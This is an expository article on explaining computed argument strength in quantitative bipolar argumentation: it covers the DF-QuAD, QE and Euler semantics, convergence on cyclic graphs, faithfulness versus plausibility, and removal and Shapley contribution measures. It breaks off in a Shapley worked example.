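# Faithful explanations of computed argument strength in explainable AI

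## Argument graphs and how an argument's strength is computed

Explainable AI research looks for ways to tell people why an AI system produced a given output. Researchers have worked on this for decades, first for expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, and more recently for machine-learning models, which fit their parameters to data. Feature attribution, a popular family of methods, scores each input feature by how far it pushed the output up or down. These scores are easy to read, but Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) point out in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* that they connect inputs to outputs without explaining the mechanism in between.

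Another approach is computational argumentation, a field of symbolic AI that represents the case for and against a conclusion as a graph. The nodes are arguments, and the edges show which arguments attack or support which others. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems of this kind that recommend films, draw up schedules, make plans and classify cases. Some of these systems use the graph to reach their conclusions, while in others a researcher extracts it afterwards from a model that works differently. Many also compute a number for the conclusion, usually between 0 and 1, called its strength. People may act on that number, but they cannot see at a glance where it came from in a graph with dozens of edges, so an explanation has to start from how it was calculated.

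### From accepting arguments to scoring them

Most of the field builds on a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It represents arguments as nodes in a graph, without internal structure, and attack is the only relation between them. A semantics is a rule for evaluating the arguments in such a graph. Dung's semantics select extensions, which are sets of arguments that one person could accept together. An extension must be conflict-free, meaning that no member attacks another, and each semantics adds further conditions, typically that the set defends its members against attacks from outside.

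Suppose c attacks b, b attacks a, and nothing attacks c. Then c stands and defeats b, so a also stands because its only attacker is defeated. If instead a and b attack each other and no other argument affects them, some of Dung's semantics return two extensions, one containing a and one containing b. In the usual terms, a person accepts an argument credulously if it belongs to at least one extension and sceptically if it belongs to all of them (recalled in Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026, *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*).

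This is too coarse for many applications. Design engineers, for example, record a decision as a question, some candidate answers, and arguments for and against each answer, and they want to know which answer comes out better and by how much. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of how to control a room's ventilation. One answer, leaving it to the building management system, has two supporting arguments: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three other arguments attack the one about elderly occupants, including that the building's target market is young professionals. The rival answer, control by the user, has one argument for it and one against. If every node starts at 0.5, the three attackers reduce the argument about elderly occupants to 0.06, so it adds little to the first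 answer's strength. The first answer ends at about 0.77 and the second at 0.5. Dung's original framework has no direct way to record that one argument supports another, and it cannot express how much better one answer is than another.

### The graph and its base scores

The structure that carries such numbers is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Some papers write QBAG, with G for graph. It is a quadruple

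$$\langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}^-, \mathcal{R}^+, \tau \rangle$$

in which $\mathcal{A}$ is a finite set of arguments, $\mathcal{R}^-$ is the attack relation and $\mathcal{R}^+$ the support relation, both sets of ordered pairs of arguments, and $\tau$ is a function that gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1. No pair may belong to both relations, so an argument cannot attack and support the same target. "Bipolar" refers to the presence of both relations. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, describe the base score, which they call initial strength, as an initial credence in the argument or a measure of its importance. The final strength, written $\sigma$, is the score after attackers and supporters have had their effect. The argument whose final strength somebody wants to explain is the topic argument.

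The definition doesn't specify where base scores come from, and practice varies widely. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, mentions scores set by hand from a source's reputation, scores computed from a source's past success rate, and counts of likes or retweets. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, consider computing scores from votes by subtracting the downvotes from the upvotes and dividing by the total. Thirty votes for and ten against give 0.5 on their scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and 0.75 on the more common scale from 0 to 1. Film recommenders take scores from reviews, other systems use a probability or a trained model's estimate, and some recent ones get them from a language model. A vote share, a probability and a retweet count measure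 different things, but the computation treats them all alike. If the base scores are poor, the final strength will be poor too, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Aggregation, then influence

A gradual semantics is a rule that computes final strengths from a QBAF. Mossakowski and Neuhaus observed that the rules then in the literature all work in two steps, and named such rules modular. First, an aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's direct attackers and supporters into one number, which is positive if support prevails and negative if attack does. Then an influence function moves the argument's base score up or down according to that number. Designers can recombine these functions, and can compare rules easily because each function's behaviour can be seen separately.

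DF-QuAD aggregates by products. (The letters DF stand for "discontinuity-free", and QuAD was its predecessor.) For an argument $x$, it computes one value for all attackers together and one for all supporters together:

$$v^-(x) = 1 - \prod_{y \text{ attacks } x} (1 - \sigma(y)), \qquad v^+(x) = 1 - \prod_{y \text{ supports } x} (1 - \sigma(y)).$$

A product over no arguments equals 1, so an argument without attackers has $v^- = 0$. The arithmetic is that of the chance that at least one of several independent events happens: two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and no number of attackers takes the value above 1. The influence step then moves the base score in proportion to the difference:

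$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} \tau(x) - \tau(x)\,\bigl(v^-(x) - v^+(x)\bigr) & \text{if } v^-(x) \ge v^+(x), \\ \tau(x) + (1 - \tau(x))\,\bigl(v^+(x) - v^-(x)\bigr) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An attack of net size 0.4 removes 40 per cent of the base score, and support of the same net size closes 40 per cent of the gap between the base score and 1. Rago and colleagues built the rule to remove a jump in QuAD. In QuAD, the older rule, an answer with very strong attackers and no supporter could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could raise it to a much higher value.

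QE, short for quadratic energy, comes from Potyka and aggregates by sums:

$$E(x) = \sum_{y \text{ supports } x} \sigma(y) \; - \sum_{y \text{ attacks } x} \sigma(y).$$

Its influence function passes this sum through a curve that starts flat, steepens and then levels off below 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \tau(x) - \tau(x)\,h(-E(x)) + (1 - \tau(x))\,h(E(x)), \qquad h(z) = \frac{\max(0,z)^2}{1 + \max(0,z)^2}.$$

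At most one of the two $h$ terms differs from zero. (Potyka's technical report misprints the factor $1-\tau(x)$ as $\tau(x)$, which would let strengths exceed 1; Kampik and colleagues print the corrected version.) Because of the square, weak arguments have very little effect. A lone attacker of strength 0.1 lowers the base score by 10 per cent under DF-QuAD and by about 1 per cent under QE.

*Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) defines the Euler-based semantics. This semantics uses the same sum as QE, but its influence function is $1 - (1-\tau^2)/(1+\tau e^{E})$. With this function, attacks cannot reduce an argument's strength below the square of its base score.

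### One small graph under three rules

In a simple example, arguments a, b and c each have a base score of 0.5. Argument b attacks the topic argument, a, and c supports b.

Under DF-QuAD, the computation starts at c, which has no attackers or supporters and so keeps 0.5. For b, the attack value is 0 and the support value is 0.5, which gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. For a, the attack value is 0.75 and the support value is 0, which gives $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.125$.

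Under QE, c again keeps 0.5. The sum for b is 0.5, and $h(0.5) = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so b rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The sum for a is −0.6, and $h(0.6) = 0.36/1.36 \approx 0.265$, so a falls to about 0.368.

| Argument | Base score | DF-QuAD | QE | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.589 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.368 | 0.413 |

The graph and the base scores are the same in every column, yet the topic argument ends almost three times as strong under QE as under DF-QuAD. Each change has the same direction under all three rules, but the rules can rank two arguments differently. Let x and y both have a base score of 0.5, let one argument of strength 0.9 attack x, and let three arguments of strength 0.5 attack y. Under DF-QuAD, y ends slightly stronger than x, at 0.0625 against 0.05. Under QE, x ends well ahead, at 0.28 against 0.15,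 because QE adds up the strengths of the attacks, which total 1.5 for y and 0.9 for x. Somebody who chooses between two options by their final strengths may therefore choose differently under another rule.

Alfano and colleagues make a similar comparison with a toy debate about AI and employment. A claim with base score 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its computed strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under QE and 0.41 under the Euler-based rule. They also report 0.62 for a fourth rule, modelled on neural networks, and take this as a sign that different rules can give opposite verdicts. However, the formula they print for that rule yields about 0.35, so all four rules lower the claim's strength in this example, by different amounts.

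### One pass without cycles, and trouble with them

Each strength in the three-argument graph was final once computed. The same holds for every acyclic graph, one in which no chain of attacks and supports leads from an argument back to itself. Such a graph has a topological order, in which every argument comes after all its attackers and supporters. An algorithm that follows this order needs to compute each argument's strength only once, because the strengths it depends on are already final. Potyka proves that the result is the limit that repeated updating would reach, and that the amount of computation grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

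If an argument graph contains a cycle, its arguments can't be ordered so that each one's strength is computed after those of its attackers and supporters. The general procedure instead sets all strengths to the base scores, then repeatedly recomputes every argument from the current values until they settle, which may never happen. Potyka gives an example from a family of graphs devised by Mossakowski and Neuhaus, in which two arguments with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1 each attack themselves and support each other. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then to 0.96, then to 0.06, and eventually alternates between nearly 0 and nearly 1, while the second does the reverse. QE also oscillates on this graph. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that no well-behaved semantics that aggregates by sums can converge on all graphs. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*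 (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines final strength as a partial function, with a special symbol for "undefined".

One remedy is to damp the influence function, for example by dividing the aggregate by a constant. With enough damping, both rules converge on the two-argument graph. But damping reduces what Potyka calls open-mindedness, the capacity to move a strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 given enough attackers or supporters. He gives the example of an argument with base score 0.9 whose attackers also have strength 0.9. Under QE, one attacker lowers its strength to about 0.50 and ten lower it to about 0.01. Under the Euler-based rule, the figures are 0.86 and 0.81, and further attackers make practically no difference. Mossakowski and Neuhaus found a rule that converges on every graph by counting only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, but it can never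 move a base score by more than 0.25.

Potyka's own remedy leaves the rule alone and changes the updating. In place of jumps to the newly computed value, each strength moves continuously towards it:

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = f_i(\sigma) - \sigma_i,$$

where $f_i(\sigma)$ is the value that the rule would assign to argument $i$ given the current strengths. Ordinary updating is a crude approximation to this equation with steps of length 1. On the two-argument graph, DF-QuAD has a resting point at about 0.64 and 0.36, which full steps keep overshooting. Steps of length 0.8 still overshoot, and with steps of 0.5 the oscillation dies out. On acyclic graphs the continuous version gives the same strengths as before. Potyka knew of no graph on which it diverges, but had no general proof that it converges either.

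*Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) proves convergence for all graphs, and its three rules are fast, taking about a tenth of a second for 3,000 arguments. To guarantee convergence, the rules give each argument two numbers. Supporters raise its acceptability above the base score, and attackers raise a separate rejectability, which weakens the argument's effect on others. In the three-argument graph, the rule that counts only the strongest attacker and supporter leaves the acceptability of a at 0.5 and sets its rejectability to 0.4. An argument therefore has no single final strength to explain, and Wang and Shen leave merging the two numbers to future work.

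Research on explaining argument strength has mostly used acyclic graphs. Kampik and colleagues (2024) defend this restriction by arguing that many applications have a hierarchy or time order that rules out cycles or lets a designer remove them. The restriction is reasonable for design decisions and layered models, but less so for online debates, where arguments do form cycles.

### Properties that explanations lean on

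Researchers compare semantics by their formal properties, often called principles or postulates. Stability requires that an argument with no attackers or supporters keep its base score. Any difference between an argument's base score and its final strength must then come from the graph, so an explanation can be sought there. Balance extends stability by requiring that an argument also keep its base score when the strengths of its attackers and supporters match exactly. DF-QuAD, QE and the Euler-based rule satisfy both properties.

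Directionality requires that influence flow only along the edges. A new attack or support on an argument z can change only the strengths of z and the arguments that z can reach by a chain of edges. In the three-argument graph, b can influence a, but a change to a does not affect b or c. Every modular semantics has this property. An explanation can therefore ignore all arguments from which no chain leads to the topic argument, and in a large graph that can be most of them.

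Monotonicity requires that an argument not lose strength when an attacker weakens or is removed, or when a supporter strengthens or is added, provided its other direct neighbours keep their strengths. Yin and colleagues prove a version of this for DF-QuAD in terms of base scores. If the only connection between two arguments is an attack, a small rise in the attacker's base score never raises the target's strength. If the only connection is a support, a small rise in the supporter's base score never lowers it. They extend the result to arguments connected by a single chain. A small rise in the first argument's base score never lowers the last argument's strength if the chain contains an even number of attacks, and never raises it if the number is odd. The chain from c to a contains one attack, so c counts against a. The guarantee does not hold when an argument is connected to the topic argument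 by more than one route, because one route may raise the topic argument's strength while another lowers it.

The word "never" in these results still allows for cases with no effect, which are common under DF-QuAD at the extremes. Once an attacker has strength 1, the product in $v^-$ is 0, and further attackers change nothing. This probably explains why Alfano and colleagues list DF-QuAD as violating monotonicity. DF-QuAD meets the condition as they word it, which requires only "equal to or greater", but it fails a stricter version in which every additional attacker of non-zero strength must have an effect.

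### New rules

Researchers are still proposing new semantics, and Alfano and colleagues' 2026 proposal illustrates what they find wrong with the existing ones. Alfano and colleagues object first that under the Euler-based rule, an argument with base score 1 stays at 1 whatever attacks it. DF-QuAD has a problem with saturation. A lone attacker of strength 1 reduces its target to 0 regardless of the base score, and two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1, leave the target at its base score, as though the sides were even. QE avoids both faults but uses only the difference between the summed strengths of the attackers and the supporters. If the target's base score is 1 and every attacker and supporter has strength 1, two attackers and no supporters give the target a strength of 0.2, and so do 102 attackers and 100 supporters, though the second debate is nearly balanced.

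Their repair rescales the QE sum by the total amount of argument on both sides. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the summed strengths of supporters and attackers, the new aggregate is

$$\delta = \frac{E\,|E|}{S^+ + S^-},$$

or 0 when there is nothing to sum; a variant divides by the larger of the two sums. The influence step stretches the base score to the range from −1 to 1, adds the aggregate, cuts off whatever falls outside that range, and shrinks the result back:

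$$\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{DReLU}(2\tau - 1 + \gamma\,\delta) + 1\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{DReLU}(z) = \max(-1, \min(1, z)).$$

DReLU, the double rectified linear unit, is the cut-off, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the neighbours get relative to the base score. With $\gamma = 1$, the debate with 102 attackers and 100 supporters now ends at 0.99, and the one with two attackers and no supporters ends at 0. The new rule still diverges on some cyclic graphs. A smoothed version is guaranteed to converge if $\gamma$ is below $2/(3d)$, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours acting on any one argument, so this guarantee requires a smaller $\gamma$ as $d$ grows. In tests on random graphs of 100 to 3,000 arguments, every proposed rule converged in at least 95 per cent of cases.

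How much the new rule improves on earlier ones depends on which cases matter to the reader. Its cut-off brings back part of the fault that Alfano and colleagues find in DF-QuAD, because with $\gamma = 1$ a lone attacker of strength 1 reduces every base score of 0.5 or less to 0. On the three-argument graph, the new rule gives the same strengths as DF-QuAD, 0.75 for b and 0.125 for a. Mossakowski and Neuhaus doubted in 2018 that everybody would ever agree on one semantics, since some of the properties express philosophical preferences or suit only some applications, and nothing since then suggests otherwise. The older rules also remain in use. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), for example, applies QE to debates that a language model has extracted from text.

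## What an explanation of a strength can be faithful to

Once a gradual semantics is chosen, the final strength of a topic argument is simply calculated. An explanation of that strength can still be right or wrong about any of three things: the computation on the graph, the AI system the graph was built from, and the real-world matter the arguments concern.

### The graph, the system behind it and the facts

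Suppose an online shop uses a trained classifier to flag fraud, and an analyst describes how it treats one order using the three-argument graph from the previous section, where the topic argument, a, ended at 0.125 under DF-QuAD. Here a is the claim that the order is genuine, its attacker b is the claim that the order does not fit the customer's habits, and b's supporter c is the claim that the delivery address is new. But the analyst has misread the classifier, which ignores addresses and reacts to the hour an order comes in. The order is genuine, and the address is new because the customer has just moved house.

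Now consider three explanations of the low score:

- "The new address lowered it." This is true of the graph, because without c the strength of a would be 0.25. It is false of the classifier, and the address is no real sign of fraud.
- "The late hour lowered it." This is true of the classifier. No argument in the graph mentions the hour, and the hour has no bearing on whether the order is genuine.
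- "It should not be low, because the customer has moved house." This gets the facts right and describes neither the graph nor the classifier.

How much a graph can differ from a system depends on where the graph came from. If the system itself reasons with the graph, which Čyras and colleagues call the intrinsic case, a true statement about the graph's computation is also true of the system's. A graph extracted afterwards may match the system completely, as with one that reproduces the scores of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. It may also match only approximately, as with graphs made from rules extracted from neural networks, and then a statement can be exactly true of the graph but false of the network.

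Even an intrinsic explanation may rest on false arguments. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations for systems that combine images and text, quotes Camburu's definition, under which a faithful explanation accurately describes how the model decides, whether or not it gives the correct grounds for solving the task. Research on argument strength mostly judges faithfulness against the graph. Yin and colleagues (2023) prove that their contributions are faithful to the graph, and they mention the fit between an extracted graph and its model as a different property, fidelity.

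### Faithful and convincing

An explanation can also convince people without being true of anything. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example is a system whose explanations come from a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns what people accept as a reason, but nothing ties its output to how the model reached its decision. They think confusing the two properties is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences.

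*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones and that nobody should deliberately avoid them. This seems right, at least for developers. If a fraud score rests on an absurd argument, a faithful explanation will look absurd and show the developer what to repair.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that hallucination researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's output sticks to what the user supplied, which has little to do with whether the model's stated reasoning is its actual reasoning.

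Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse in argument graphs because the parts of a graph already read like reasons. For example, a topic argument under DF-QuAD might have two attackers, a dull one of strength 1 and a vivid one of strength 0.9. The vivid attacker gives a more plausible explanation of the topic argument's strength, but deleting it doesn't change that strength, because the dull attacker alone reduces it to 0.

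Faithfulness to an argument graph is much easier to check than faithfulness to a neural network. Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore test faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to another. For deep networks, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until the ground truth is settled. With an argument graph, every base score, edge and formula is visible, so anyone can check a statement about the computation by redoing it.

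### Is the graph its own explanation?

This openness suggests that there may be nothing left to explain. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call the argument graph behind a treatment recommendation an "inherently faithful explanation" of it. A deflationary view goes one step further and holds that the graph with its formula is all the explanation anybody needs. As an argument, it runs as follows:

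1. A complete and exact explanation of a computed number consists of the inputs and the rule from which the number follows.
2. The graph with its base scores supplies the inputs, and the gradual semantics is the rule.
3. Any shorter account leaves something out, and so can only be less faithful.
4. Therefore nobody needs an explanation beyond the graph and its semantics.

Premise 2 is correct, and the conclusion is reasonable for a small graph. A reader who has followed the arithmetic for a graph of three arguments knows everything about the result.

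This view is harder to defend for large graphs. Yin and colleagues (2023) reproduce a graph that Chi and colleagues built to detect fraud in e-commerce. They note in the caption that readers need not be able to make out the contents, because what matters is the graph's size and complexity. Together with the semantics, such a graph provides everything that premise 1 requires, but a reader cannot tell by looking at it which arguments affected the strengths of the arguments just below the root, or by how much.

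An argument's distance from the topic argument is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose the topic argument has a base score of 0.5 and two attackers, b with base score 1 and e with base score 0.1, and that d, with base score 0.4, attacks b. Under DF-QuAD, the topic argument's final strength is 0.18. Removing e, a direct attacker, would raise it to 0.2, while removing d, which is two steps away, would lower it to 0. Removing d therefore changes the strength nine times as much as removing e. The pattern of edges is no better a guide, because each argument's influence changes with the base scores even when the edges stay the same.

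Premise 1 is therefore too broad, because it counts whatever determines a number as an explanation of it. Someone who asks whether d mattered wants a fact that follows from the graph but takes further computation to find. The reader could do this computation, or have a machine do it, but would still have to decide what to compute, and the results would answer the question. Premise 3 is also wrong, because a short statement misleads only if it is false or if the reader takes it to answer a different question. "Without d, the strength would have been 0" leaves out most of the calculation but is exactly true.

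### Different questions about the same number

The second danger is a general one. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so one can judge it only against a definite claim, and that many explanations leave open what they claim. They show that published tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, two common tests evaluate explanations that pick out the words behind a classification. One keeps only those words and checks that the model's score stays high, and the other deletes them and checks that the score falls. If either of two words is enough for the classification, an explanation that names just one of them does well on the first test and badly on the second.

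Somebody who asks about the strength of a topic argument may want to know any of the following:

- **Why does it have this strength and not its base score?** An answer has to account for the whole difference.
- **What if this argument were absent?** An answer comes from deleting the argument and recomputing.
- **What if this argument were slightly weaker?** An answer comes from lowering its base score a little and recomputing.
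- **Why did this option come out ahead of that one?** An answer has to compare effects on two topic arguments.

A true answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. Suppose two attackers, each of strength 1, reduce a topic argument's strength from 0.5 to 0 under DF-QuAD. It is true of each attacker that deleting it alone would change nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither contributes to the 0.

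Shanklin and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, from consumer credit. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but add nothing separately. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. A Shapley calculation, which averages a factor's effect over all orders in which the factors could be added, gives 2 to each of the two joint factors. A notice limited to two reasons therefore lists the delinquency and the inquiries. The Shapley values divide the total of 9.5 fairly, but they are a poor guide to what to correct, since removing either joint factor alone would take away the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant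 to check it.

Deleting an argument and weakening it can even have opposite effects. In a graph from Kampik and colleagues (2024), the topic argument has a base score of 0.5, one supporter and two attackers. These three neighbours have base scores of 0 and get all their strength from another argument, e, which supports each of them. If e has a base score of 0.8, the topic argument has a final strength of 0.42 under DF-QuAD. Deleting e raises this to 0.5, but lowering e's base score to 0.7 reduces it to 0.395. Someone who learns that the topic argument would be stronger without e, but who can only weaken e a little, would therefore make the topic argument weaker by doing so.

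An explanation of one option's strength may not explain why that option was chosen over another. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to rate defendants' risk of reoffending, using labels they had deliberately biased against African-American defendants, then represented it as an argument graph. The network rated one African-American defendant as Medium risk, and changing race alone turned the rating to Low. Yet when measured by the effect of small changes, race's contribution to the strength of Medium was −0.0175, the smallest in magnitude of the eight inputs. For the question "why Medium and not Low?", race had the largest contribution, 0.2764. This is its contribution to Medium minus its contribution to Low, so its contribution to Low must have been about −0.29. Race hardly affected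 the strength of Medium but strongly reduced that of Low. An auditor who asked only "why Medium?" would therefore have missed the bias, even though the figure was correct.

### Stating the requirements first

Since different questions need different standards, it helps to state a standard before judging methods by it. In the axiomatic approach, researchers state precise requirements, called axioms, and prove which methods meet them. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, did this for methods that explain classifiers. They consider general explanations, which give the reasons why a classifier assigns a class at all. Each reason is a set of feature values. A value is relevant to a class if changing it alone can move some case out of the class, and core if every case in the class has it.

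| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | The method gives at least one reason for every class. |
| Explainability | No reason is empty. |
| Irreducibility | Dropping any value from a reason would make it fit a case from another class. |
| Feasibility | Every reason fits at least one case in its class. |
| Representativity | Every case in the class fits at least one of the reasons. |
| Relevance | Reasons contain only relevant values. |
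| Coreness | Reasons contain only core values. |
| Exhaustivity | Every relevant value appears in some reason. |
| Completeness | Every core value appears in some reason. |
| Coherence | No possible case fits reasons for two different classes. |

In the running example, a college admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one further condition: not being a first-time entrant, having work experience, or having good grades. Passing the exam together with any one of these conditions is a sufficient reason for admission, but the only necessary reason is passing the exam. Rejection has no necessary reason, because some rejected applicants failed the exam and others passed it but met none of the further conditions. A method that uses only core values must therefore give an empty reason for rejection or no reason at all, so no method can satisfy Success, Explainability and Coreness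 together. Coreness also conflicts with Exhaustivity, because good grades are relevant to admission but not core.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim also prove that exactly one method satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence, namely the one that returns all the minimal sufficient reasons. It satisfies every other axiom in the table except Coreness.

Coherence is the axiom that matters most in practice. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) illustrates a version of it with animals. If mice are put in one class because they milk their young, and eagles in another because they lay eggs, the platypus fits both reasons. According to Amgoud and Ben-Naim, LIME and Anchors, two popular tools that work from a sample of cases, violate Coherence. A user who sees the explanations one at a time could easily miss the fault, because each may look fine by itself.

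Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, extend the approach to explanations of how a decision could have been different. They use nine axioms, identify seven combinations of them that no method can satisfy, and derive five distinct types of explanation. Nearly all existing methods produce the same type.

Such proofs cover every case the definitions allow, which no set of experiments can do, and an impossibility theorem saves people from searching for a method that cannot exist. But proofs do not establish that an axiom is worth having. Coreness makes sense for someone asking what all admitted applicants have in common, but it does not help a rejected applicant. An axiom's name is not a reliable guide to its content either. Yin and colleagues (2023) use "explainability" for the property that an explanation always exists, which is closer to what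 Amgoud and Ben-Naim call Success. A proof about a graph's arithmetic also cannot show that the graph matches the classifier behind it or that its arguments are true.

The ten axioms also do not apply directly to argument strength, because they concern sets of feature values, whereas many explanations of a strength consist of signed numbers. Researchers who work on argument graphs have therefore written their own requirements. One example is that the sign of an argument's contribution must match the effect of deleting that argument. None of the measures Kampik and colleagues (2024) studied satisfies all of their requirements, so they propose using the requirements to choose a measure that suits a given use.

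## Three ways to measure what an argument contributed

A contribution is a signed number that measures how much one argument raised or lowered the topic argument's strength. Researchers usually compute it by deleting the argument, averaging its effect over subsets of the other arguments, or slightly changing its base score. Each method is suited to a different question from the previous section.

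In the three-argument graph, argument c supports b, b attacks the topic argument a, and all base scores are 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, b ends at 0.75 and a ends at 0.125, which is 0.375 below its base score. The measures differ in how much of this loss they assign to b and how much to c.

### Deleting the argument

The removal contribution of an argument $x$ to the topic argument $a$ is

$$\phi^{R}_a(x) = \sigma(a) - \sigma_{-x}(a),$$

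where $\sigma_{-x}(a)$ is the strength of $a$ after someone deletes $x$ with all its edges and recomputes. It answers the question "what difference does it make that this argument is there?" Without b, nothing attacks a, which keeps its base score of 0.5, so b contributes $0.125 - 0.5 = -0.375$. Without c, b drops to 0.5 and a rises to 0.25, so c contributes $0.125 - 0.25 = -0.125$.

Together these come to −0.5, which is more strength than argument a lost. Argument c harms a only by strengthening b, so deleting b also removes c's effect on a. Deleting c removes the same effect, so 0.125 of the loss is counted twice.

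*Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation* (Delobelle and Villata, 2019) introduced two versions of this measure for graphs that contain only attacks. The first, plain removal, deletes an argument and records how much the topic argument's strength changes. One rule the paper uses to compute strength is the h-categoriser, which divides 1 by the sum of 1 and the strengths of an argument's attackers. In the paper's example, f and g attack e, which attacks d, which attacks the topic argument. Another argument, of strength 0.5, also attacks the topic argument, whose final strength is 0.444. Deleting e, which defends the topic argument against d, lowers this to 0.4, so e's contribution is 0.044. Deleting e, f and g together gives the same result, because f and g can affect the topic argument only through e. Delobelle and Villata objected that the number for e therefore includes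 the effect of f and g, and this led to the second version.

Their solution was to measure e at its strongest. They delete its attackers, f and g, then compare the topic argument's strength with and without e. In the example, that strength is 0.5 with e and 0.4 without it, so e now gets $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. The harm f and g do together, −0.056, counts against them and no longer reduces e's score.

In 2022, Čyras, Kampik and Weng, in *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*, carried both versions over to graphs with supports. Their form of the variant leaves the neighbouring arguments in place and cuts only the attacks and supports that point at $x$:

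$$\phi^{R'}_a(x) = \sigma_{\text{cut } x}(a) - \sigma_{-x}(a).$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{cut } x}(a)$ is the strength of $a$ when $x$ is present but its strength is fixed at its base score. Cutting c's support leaves b at 0.5 and a at 0.25, so b contributes $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$. No argument attacks or supports c, so its contribution is still −0.125.

For b, the two versions differ by 0.125, the extra damage b does because c supports it. Plain removal attributes this damage to b, and the variant leaves it out. Čyras and colleagues defend plain removal, without settling the matter, by saying that an argument "absorbs" the contributions of the arguments behind it, and that those arguments can affect the topic argument only because it exists. This is a good reason to use plain removal if the reader may want to act on the number. If a moderator strikes b from the debate, a rises from 0.125 to 0.5,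 as expected from plain removal's figure of −0.375. The variant's −0.25 compares two graphs, neither of which produced the strength of 0.125. It is still the better figure for judging b on its own merits, for instance when b and c come from different people.

The variant's two values sum to −0.375, which is exactly the strength that a lost. This always happens when the arguments form a single chain, but not in general. For example, two separate attackers of strength 0.5 also reduce a from 0.5 to 0.125, but deleting either one raises it only to 0.25. Both versions then give each attacker −0.125, which leaves a third of the loss unattributed.

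### Averaging over coalitions

The Shapley contribution divides the whole loss or gain. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. Here the players are all the arguments except the topic argument, and the payoff is the change in the topic argument's strength. If $N$ is the set of these players and $n$ their number, the contribution in the form used by Yin and colleagues (2026) is

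$$\phi^{S}_a(x) = \sum_{B \subseteq N \setminus \{x\}} \frac{|B|!\,(n-|B|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\sigma_{B \cup \{x\}}(a) - \sigma_{B}(a)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_B(a)$ is the strength of $a$ in a graph that contains only $a$ and the arguments in $B$. The set $B$ is called a coalition. Its weight is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $B$ arrive before $x$. The measure answers the question "what is this argument's share of the total change?"

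With two players, each has two possible coalitions to join, and each coalition has weight 1/2.

| Argument added | Coalition already there | Strength of a before | Strength of a after | Change | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | none | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| b | c | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.1875 |
| c | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| c | b | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.0625 |

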